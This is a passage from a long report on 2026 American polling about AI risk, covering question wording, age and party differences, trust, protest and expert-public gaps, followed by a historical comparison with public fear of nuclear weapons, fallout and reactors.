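| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

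Concern rose in every age group in 2023. After that, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Each group makes up between a fifth and a quarter of adults, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the overall figure. The margin of error for an age group in a survey of this size is perhaps five or six points, so neither change is likely to be chance.

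Concern about jobs probably explains part of young adults' growing worry about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 to 73 percent. People aged 50 to 64 are just as likely to expect this (72 percent), yet they have become calmer about AI, perhaps because most of them will have retired by then. Young adults have also become more negative about AI in areas that have little to do with their own careers. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found them more pessimistic than in 2022 about whether AI in medicine will help patients. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that they drove a rise in worries about the environment and education.

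Other pollsters disagree about which generation worries most. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from an advocacy group that favors regulation, puts concern at 41 percent among voters aged 18 to 34 and 73 percent among those 65 and older. Pew found a far narrower gap in the same month, probably because it asked a different question and did not limit its sample to voters. There is stronger evidence that young people have become more worried. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes toward AI, after improving for two years, worsened in 2026, especially among young adults.

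### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed the public during or just after the alarm of September 2026. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, right after Amodei's essay. Asked about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it.

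The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

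The most widely repeated figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, for a total of 73 percent. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

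These polls differ in quality. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers and AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, while many online polls rely on volunteers. Roser left volunteer polls out of a comparison of AI surveys, citing one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, only 3 percent agreed. Some volunteers click through a survey without reading it, which inflates rare and extreme answers. That is a reason to be wary of any online poll in which one person in six calls the destruction of humanity almost certain.

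### Whether the September alarm moved opinion

To tell whether an alarm made the public more afraid, the same pollster must have asked the same question before and after it. Quinnipiac asked twice whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good. In September the figures were 53 and 34 percent. Either poll could be off by about three points, so they could have missed a small shift, but a large rise in fear would have shown up.

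Most Americans also thought AI was moving too fast well before September. About two-thirds said so in Pew's February 2026 survey, and 71 percent in a May poll for *The Economist*, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's 64 percent is no higher than either, though the comparison is rough because the polls come from different pollsters.

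Two findings suggest otherwise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on interviews from September 18 to 21, when the story was still in the news, so the rise it found may have been short-lived. Park reports that Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October and found more people worried about the speed of AI than before, but that rise could have come at any time since Pew's previous survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same questions to about 1,300 people in February and March and again in June and July. Repeating those questions now would be a clearer test.

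On this evidence, the alarm may have increased some specific worries, especially about speed, but it did not change people's overall view of AI. One reason to expect this is that most Americans already thought in March that AI would do more harm than good, so bad news could not convert them to that view.

Partisanship may affect public confidence in AI more than the news does. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans, while the total stayed at about 46 percent. The simplest explanation is that a Republican president had embraced the AI industry and voters took their cue from him.

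The gap between the parties depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. The gap was 22 points in AP-NORC's poll, where 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI is developing too fast, and 24 points when YouGov asked whether the risks are "very serious". Answering questions about speed and seriousness comes close to judging whether Trump is right to reject a slowdown, which he had called a conspiracy two weeks before the AP-NORC poll. Even so, a majority of Republicans disagreed with him about the pace. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finds the lack of polarization striking compared with almost every other issue.

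### What the wording does

In 2026 pollsters asked about the end of humanity in at least four ways:

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, early in the year | They are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico, September | The risk that advanced AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
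| Quinnipiac, September | They are concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

The 27 percent figure comes from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and the 41 percent from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. Wording probably explains more of the spread than timing does, although the polls with the highest figures came after the alarm. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as a homeowner who insures against fire may be. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "will cause". Roser takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that 73 percent believe there is a risk to human survival, which is fair, but the result does not show that 73 percent expect humanity to die out.

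In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. Since misuse could also wipe out humanity, a person can answer "very concerned" while thinking only of people misusing AI.

Poll results also depend on whether the question offers a middle option. Pew's does, and 37 percent choose it. In March, Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately and found that 80 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 35 percent were at least somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Those shares add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent must be both. Quinnipiac's 80 percent is therefore compatible with Pew's finding that half are mainly concerned.

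The options a poll offers matter most when it asks what to do about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Public First had people choose between pausing and continuing, and 48 percent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted to slow down. Evidently, many people who accept a pause when it is the only restriction offered prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. AIPI found a similar pattern with data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Support for banning them locally fell from 57 to 38 percent once respondents could choose safety standards instead.

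### Concern and priorities

Pollsters measure salience, the weight people give an issue relative to others, by asking which issue matters most. Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. Hardly anyone named AI in 2025. When pollsters instead ask people how worried they are about AI, the issue looks more pressing because the mention of AI brings it to mind.

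Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters measured both belief and priority in the same people. While 27 percent called extinction from AI likely, just 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of the sample called extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So roughly one in 14 of those who think AI will probably wipe out humanity ranked it as a top issue, only slightly more than the roughly one in 18 among everyone else.

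Some respondents may have meant little by "likely". Telling a pollster that humanity is doomed has no consequences for the person saying it, and people say similar things about nuclear war or the climate. Others may sincerely believe it but not see how to vote on it. An issue decides votes only if people care about it and think one candidate would handle it better. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republican Party more, and 39 percent think neither would do a good job.

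People are also more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in general than to worry about losing their own. Pew found that 71 percent of adults expect fewer jobs, but in Quinnipiac's March poll only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. Both views can be reasonable, because if AI eliminated one job in five, four in five workers would still keep theirs. But the fear most people share is then largely for others, and that kind of fear seldom determines how people vote.

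Data centers are the exception. In that March poll, 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community, and local voters have since rejected such projects. But 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use. These are objections to having a large factory nearby, and many of the same people would presumably oppose a cement plant too.

### Dread, the unknown and "AI anxiety"

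The surveys suggest that AI ranks high for dread on the map of dread risk and unknown risk. The Quinnipiac result suggests that people can imagine AI being catastrophic, and the 8 in 10 who want the government to keep AI under human control do not take that control for granted. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who answered the AP-NORC poll. He brought up *The Terminator*, said he expected self-driving trucks to take his job, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

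These fears, together with AI's novelty, make public attitudes toward AI similar to those toward nuclear power, with two differences. First, AI was a serious fear but not the leading one. In an April 2023 YouGov survey about possible causes of human extinction, 46 percent of Americans worried about AI and about two-thirds worried about nuclear weapons. Second, people choose to use AI, and about half of American adults use chatbots. People usually tolerate risks they take voluntarily, but familiarity with AI has done little to reassure them. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about it.

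A single measure of public worry also hides the range of things "AI" covers. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge 71 statements about what AI might do. Respondents found many of the scenarios both likely and risky, but how much they valued a scenario depended more on its benefits than on its risks. This helps explain how people can fear AI and still use it.

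The most widely used questionnaire on AI anxiety, by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang (2022), asks people to rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Eight concern the stress of learning to use AI, six the loss of jobs, four the chance that AI will malfunction, escape control or fall into the wrong hands, and three the creepiness of humanlike robots. Researchers often add the ratings into one score, which can mislead because someone who dreads only having to learn new software can score higher than someone who expects a catastrophe. A person who gives a 7 to the eight statements about learning and a 1 to everything else scores 69, while a person who gives a 7 only to the four about control and misuse scores 45. Li and Huang (2020) distinguish eight kinds of AI anxiety, including anxiety about existential risk, which is more useful as long as researchers report the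 kinds separately.

Such scales were built to predict whether students and employees will adopt AI tools. They do this well, but they are a poor guide to what the public wants from lawmakers.

### Trust in companies and government

Most Americans have little trust in AI companies or in the government's ability to regulate AI. In September, 74 percent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pew found in February that 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. In May, 78 percent told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, though 71 percent also thought the companies wanted scientific and medical advances. By March, an NBC News poll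 had found AI less popular than the immigration agency ICE, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

People overwhelmingly support regulating AI even though they have little faith in government. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. The word "independent" probably raised support, because it suggests oversight by someone other than the industry or Congress. People may also distrust companies more than they distrust government. AIPI, whose aims may have shaped its questions, found that voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent.

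Despite this distrust, about half of the Politico respondents believed that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone mean it, while 26 percent thought the statements were marketing. So a fair number of Americans must think that the people building AI sincerely fear it but cannot be relied on to handle it. This may be one reason that the leaders' calls for a slowdown did not raise their standing.

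### Experts and the public

In 2024 Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and to 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly among authors and speakers at AI conferences. It published the comparison in April 2025:

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
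| Worry that the government won't regulate AI enough | 58% | 56% |

Experts' greater knowledge does not fully explain why they fear AI less than the public does, because experts with similar knowledge disagree. Among the experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country. Experts also shared the public's worry that regulation would be too weak, and they have not dismissed the risk of a catastrophe, which they put at a median of 5 percent.

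Self-interest and self-selection probably account for much of the gap. Three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public, and people who expect little from AI seldom choose to work on it. The two groups may also reach different conclusions because they weigh the same risks and benefits differently. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* found that when German laypeople judged AI's overall value, risk counted about half as much as benefit, while for academic experts it counted a third as much.

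### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In 2025 Pew asked its yearly question in 25 countries, and the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34 percent. The United States and Italy were highest at 50 percent, and South Korea was lowest at 16 percent. The polling firm Ipsos found an even wider range in 2024 when it asked whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The true gap is probably smaller, because Ipsos polls online and its respondents in China and several other countries are richer, more urban and better educated than the general population.

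A worldwide poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation found in 2019 that 47 percent of North Americans expected AI to be mostly harmful over the next 20 years, compared with 9 percent of people in China. Western news coverage of the risk of extinction from AI cannot have created this difference, because the coverage came later.

National wealth is a popular explanation for why people in some countries worry more than others, but trust in government fits better, at least at the extremes. People whose living standards have risen quickly may associate new machines with a better life, and people in rich countries may think they have more to lose. But South Korea is rich and calm, while Brazil is much poorer than the United States and almost as worried. In Pew's survey, 89 percent of Indians, 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and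 Greeks were among the most worried. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a generally hopeful person may trust the government and welcome AI for the same reason. In authoritarian countries, people may also hesitate to tell a stranger that they fear something their leaders promote.

### From worry to protest

If 38 percent of American adults are very concerned that AI may threaten human survival, that is about 100 million people. Very few of them have ever protested. PauseAI, the best-known group, began in the Netherlands in 2023 and holds small, legal demonstrations. About 60 people came to one outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. Stop AI, based in San Francisco, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and its members have gone to jail for it. In September 2025 one man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic for several weeks. Even at the height of public attention,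 when the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety on October 5, 2026, the Associated Press photographed only "a small group" with signs outside City Hall (photo caption in Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Low turnout is normal for a cause whose benefits everyone would share. People who stay home gain as much from a safer world as those who march, and one more marcher makes little difference. Movements can overcome this when their members already know one another, through a union, a church or a neighborhood, and when they have an obvious target. Opponents of a data center have both advantages. People who fear superintelligence are scattered, and the decisions they want to change are made in a few offices in California by executives who often say they agree with them. The belief that one can do nothing about AI, which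 Theusch expressed, is probably a more common reason for staying home than indifference.

Violence has been even rarer. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat it linked to a man formerly involved with Stop AI. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's house, and the same month someone shot at an Indianapolis city councilor's home and left a note opposing data centers. Nobody was hurt in these incidents. PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, which would turn the public against them and give companies a reason to treat critics as a security problem. But anyone who tells a large audience that a few companies may soon kill everyone has to expect a handful of listeners to conclude that force is justified.

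## Fear of nuclear weapons and nuclear power

People who warn about AI often compare it with nuclear technology, which relies on fission. A neutron that hits a uranium-235 nucleus can split it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a bomb, this chain reaction ends in about a millionth of a second, while reactor operators hold it steady and use the heat to make electricity. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, and separating it takes an enormous plant, so only a government with a wartime budget could build the first bombs.

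In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), Spencer Weart, a physicist turned historian, traces some of the fear to the years after 1901, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that radioactive elements turn into other elements. Soddy soon speculated that the right detonator might destroy the planet, and H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. Weart argues that these images, along with those of the mad scientist and the gleaming city of the future, later shaped how people saw real bombs and reactors. It is hard to test how much an image changes anyone's judgment, but his argument may help explain why the dread of nuclear weapons could extend to power stations.

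### The scientists who built the bomb

Physicists tried to regulate themselves before anyone had a bomb. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the United States, urged colleagues to stop publishing findings on fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the disappearance of such papers from an American journal inadvertently alerted Soviet physicists, who concluded that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow to take it seriously.

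In June 1945, a committee at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, sent the Franck Report (1945) to the Secretary of War. James Franck chaired the committee, and Szilard was a member. They argued that the alternatives to an international agreement would not work. Secrecy would fail because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. Buying up uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Having more bombs would not protect the United States either, since an outnumbered enemy would be tempted to strike first. An agreement would require trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would damage. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.

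Four senior physicists who advised the government rejected the idea of a demonstration. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, which Arthur Compton signed, they wrote that no demonstration was likely to end the war, but added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political problems. The Chicago scientists were right, however, that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected a much longer monopoly. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he persuaded President Truman of this, partly because secrecy rules kept scientists who disagreed from making their case.

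The Franck committee's warning was secret and had no effect. The public learned of the danger on August 6, 1945, when an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

Two months later Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to write. The bill could have put serving officers in charge of atomic research and sent scientists to prison for sharing what they knew. Its sponsor in the House allowed one day of hearings, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Scientists at the bomb laboratories, who knew one another through the project, organized against the bill. Garisto, writing for the American Physical Society, reports that the four main sites agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week. The scientists' new federation had a small office and one secretary, but the League of Women Voters, a large federation of trade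 unions and the Farm Bureau took its side. Some prominent colleagues did not join them, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory at Los Alamos and supported the bill.

Truman dropped the bill before the end of November, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The act gave a commission of five civilians control of the country's bomb plants and nuclear material. The scientists were also lucky in their timing, because the Army held the plants under wartime arrangements that could not continue indefinitely. Congress was going to pass some law, so the scientists only had to influence which one it chose.

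The scientists who campaigned for the Atomic Energy Act did not get everything they wanted. After news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, Congress added harsh penalties for revealing secrets, and whole categories of nuclear research became secret by default. The FBI and a congressional committee later investigated members of the scientists' federation for communist sympathies. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield* that by 1948 Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for the act, was complaining that the civilian commissioners were afraid to displease conservatives and the armed forces. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that the commission kept nearly all the bombs under Truman, but that the military obtained almost all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onward. Congress abolished the commission in the 1970s, but a civilian department still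 designs and builds American nuclear weapons, so the act's main principle, civilian control, has lasted for eighty years.

### Why international control failed

The scientists also wanted to put the bomb under international control, and for a few months the US government seemed to agree. In March 1946 a State Department committee published a plan, much of it Oppenheimer's work. The committee thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating, so it proposed a United Nations authority that would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would end up far ahead.

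Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Before presenting it, Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months.

A large part of the dispute was over the order of the steps, with each government proposing an order that was safe for itself and dangerous for the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first have revealed where its uranium was, and the United States would have given up its bombs last. If the Americans had withdrawn partway through, they would have kept their bombs and known where the Soviet uranium was. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were building.

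A UN commission approved Baruch's plan on December 31, 1946, with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council blocked it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. By the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The plan's technical basis was also faulty, because Oppenheimer wrongly believed that chemists could "denature" uranium so that it would run a reactor but not explode.

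Public fear did not help much either. In polls from September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, and 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long, so at least 60 percent must have believed both. They were afraid, but they wanted to keep the advantage while it lasted. In October, 67 percent liked the idea of the major powers agreeing never to use the bomb, but only 17 percent supported control through the Security Council. As with AI today, support depended heavily on which remedy the pollster described.

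### Fallout

The next alarm began on March 1, 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about six million tons of TNT, but it reached fifteen million because a form of lithium they had thought inert also contributed to the reaction. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

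After Castle Bravo, people far from any war had reason to fear the bomb. Fallout contains strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a "full-blown fallout scare". Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90 turned up in milk and wheat in 1959. The fear also reached cinemas, with a film about giant ants emerging from a test site in New Mexico.

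Scientists warned of nuclear dangers in several ways. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, signed by Albert Einstein shortly before his death and by nine others. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year, scientists and residents in St. Louis began asking parents to mail in their children's baby teeth. They eventually collected about 320,000, and the first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had been rising. While the manifesto and petition relied on their signers' reputations, the tooth collection gave people who doubted the government's reassurances a measurement they could look at, which thousands of families had helped produce.

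The Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons laboratories resisted. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, debated Pauling on television in 1958 and argued that fallout did negligible harm and that the country needed the tests. In a later study for Congress, US health agencies estimated that fallout would cause roughly 11,000 cancer deaths among Americans. That is about one death for every 15,000 people in the country in the mid-1950s, so Teller could truthfully call the risk to any one person small while Pauling warned, also truthfully, that thousands would die.

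After 1957, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) became the leading American campaign against nuclear testing. One of its advertisements, captioned "Dr. Spock is worried", showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known pediatrician, frowning at a little girl.

### What produced the test ban

The Soviet Union first proposed ending nuclear tests in 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that the West was bound to reject. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, the cost of the arms race and public concern about health led Eisenhower to endorse a ban in 1957. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue. But the talks stalled over inspections, which the Americans demanded and the Soviets regarded as spying, and the Soviet Union resumed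 testing in September 1961. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

That October the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963.

Fear of fallout cannot explain why the test ban treaty came in 1963, because that fear had been high for years. In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister offered a ban on atmospheric tests, much like the later treaty, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. By 1963 the Cuban crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Soviet scientists had shown that they could improve their weapons by testing underground, as Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* notes. Kennedy also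 hoped the treaty would slow the spread of the bomb to other countries. To win over his generals, he promised vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories.

The treaty banned the tests that caused most of the public's feared fallout, but the governments had a second reason to ban those tests, because each side could detect them from abroad without inspectors. The public's influence is clearer in the politics around the treaty. Eisenhower might not have taken up a ban without the outcry, and Kennedy thought strong public support was essential for getting the treaty through the Senate. Norman Cousins, a co-chairman of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the June 1963 speech that opened the final talks, according to Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023). Fear kept a ban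 on the agenda for nine years, but the crisis and the generals' conditions determined when the two governments signed one and how much it left out.

The treaty reduced fallout. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but no country has done so since. The treaty did not slow the arms race. Boyer points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. That comparison overstates the increase, since the moratorium covered almost three of the earlier years, but testing did not decline.

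Public concern fell much faster than the number of weapons. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans called war the country's most urgent problem, but only 16 percent did in 1965. One student peace group disbanded after only 25 delegates came to its 1964 convention. Boyer thinks people felt safer because relations with Moscow had improved and because they could not see underground tests. Publicity for the "peaceful atom" also offered a more cheerful view of nuclear technology, and nuclear strategy had become a subject for specialists. Some specialists remained gloomy. Mueller (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau still expected a nuclear world war.

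### Experts with several employers

According to a review by Matias (2026), the historian Benjamin Wilson argues in *Strange Stability* that leading scientists advised the government, campaigned in public for arms control and consulted privately for weapons makers at the same time. Wilson calls the policy that suited all three roles "development without deployment", which meant continuing to pay for research on a weapon without installing it.

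Wilson's most striking example is the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. In 1968 they published a famous article in *Scientific American* opposing a planned missile defense system. According to Wilson, their first draft had supported the system, the magazine's editors steered them toward opposing it, and both men had contracts with weapons makers.

A paid consultant can still be right. Bethe and Garwin argued that an attacker could fool the defense with cheap decoys, and other physicists could check that reasoning regardless of who paid Bethe and Garwin. The conflict of interest matters more for questions that calculation cannot settle, such as whether to continue research on a dangerous system. An expert whose income depends on research contracts is unlikely to recommend ending the research, and in Wilson's account few did. Matias sees the same pattern in AI, where technologists argue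 that only more work on dangerous systems can protect society from them.

### Reactors before and after Three Mile Island

The 1946 act had made nuclear material a government monopoly. Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, and by 1973 the United States had 37 working reactors. Opposition grew with the industry. Residents fought particular plants, some engineers doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work, and environmental groups won a 1971 court ruling that forced the Atomic Energy Commission to consider environmental damage. Critics objected that the commission both promoted and regulated reactors. Congress accepted this objection in 1974 and moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1976 California banned new reactors until the country had a way to dispose of the waste. Weart thinks that some of the anxiety about bombs had moved to reactors.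 That would fit the timing in Boyer's account, though opponents also had ordinary reasons to worry about accidents and waste.

On March 28, 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve was sent the signal to close, and the operators wrongly concluded that it had closed. They believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

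The containment building held, and people nearby received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. But for several days officials contradicted one another about the danger, and around 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

The regulator stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year. It then required better control rooms, more operator training and evacuation plans for the surrounding area. In December 1979, the industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Members had good reason to take it seriously, because one careless company could ruin them all and the institute's ratings came to affect each plant's insurance costs. The institute is one of the more successful cases of self-regulation, but it worked alongside a government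 regulator that could close a plant.

American reactor orders were falling before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although many people blame the accident for the roughly three decades without new orders after 1978. Orders peaked in 1973, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, then slowed to about 3 percent. Over ten years, a utility needs 97 percent more electricity at the higher rate but only 34 percent more at the lower one, so about two-thirds of the planned growth was unnecessary. Rising interest rates also made reactors much more expensive, because most of their cost comes before they sell any power. Utilities canceled coal plants in the same years, even though few people feared them.

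Cost and fear partly overlap as explanations, since opponents' lawsuits and the safety rules they demanded made reactors slower and more expensive to build. New rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island forced companies to rebuild parts of half-finished plants. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the local utility spent about $6 billion on a reactor that never sold electricity commercially, because the county refused to take part in the evacuation plan that the rules now required. Most likely, falling demand and rising costs ended the boom, and the accident led to the cancellation of some weak projects and kept the industry from recovering.

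### Why countries reacted differently

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a group of UN agencies later estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. In March 2011 a tsunami that killed some 18,000 people also caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The government has attributed one death to the radiation, but more than 2,000 to the stress and disruption of evacuation and its aftermath.

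| Country | After Chernobyl | After Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its last reactors in 1990 | Voted down a plan to start again |
| Germany | The western state ordered no more reactors | Closed eight reactors within months and the last three in 2023 |
| France | Kept building | Planned to reduce nuclear power's share, then dropped the plan |
| Japan | Kept building | Shut every reactor, created a new regulator and began restarts in 2015 |
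| China | Opened its first reactors in the 1990s | Paused approvals for 19 months, then resumed building quickly |

Local danger explains little of this. France and West Germany are neighbors, and neither had a reactor like the one at Chernobyl. But Germany had plenty of coal and a Green party in parliament, while France had little coal and a state-owned power company that was hard to challenge in elections or the courts. Two weeks after Fukushima, the Greens won a state election in a conservative stronghold. The German government also reversed its recent decision to extend the lives of its reactors. An accident seems to produce a lasting ban where opponents are already organized and people can imagine doing without the technology.

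Restrictions can also cause deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear plant closures after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air.

### The five questions

| | The bomb, 1945–46 | Fallout, 1954–63 | American reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Scientists who had built it | Outside scientists, then parents and peace groups | Residents, environmental groups and some engineers |
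| What spread it | Hiroshima | Castle Bravo | Three Mile Island |
| Who resisted | The Army at home, and both governments abroad | Weapons laboratories and generals | Utilities and reactor makers |
| What rule, how soon | Civilian control within a year, but no treaty | A partial ban after nine years | Stricter safety rules and self-regulation within about 18 months |
| Did it last | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

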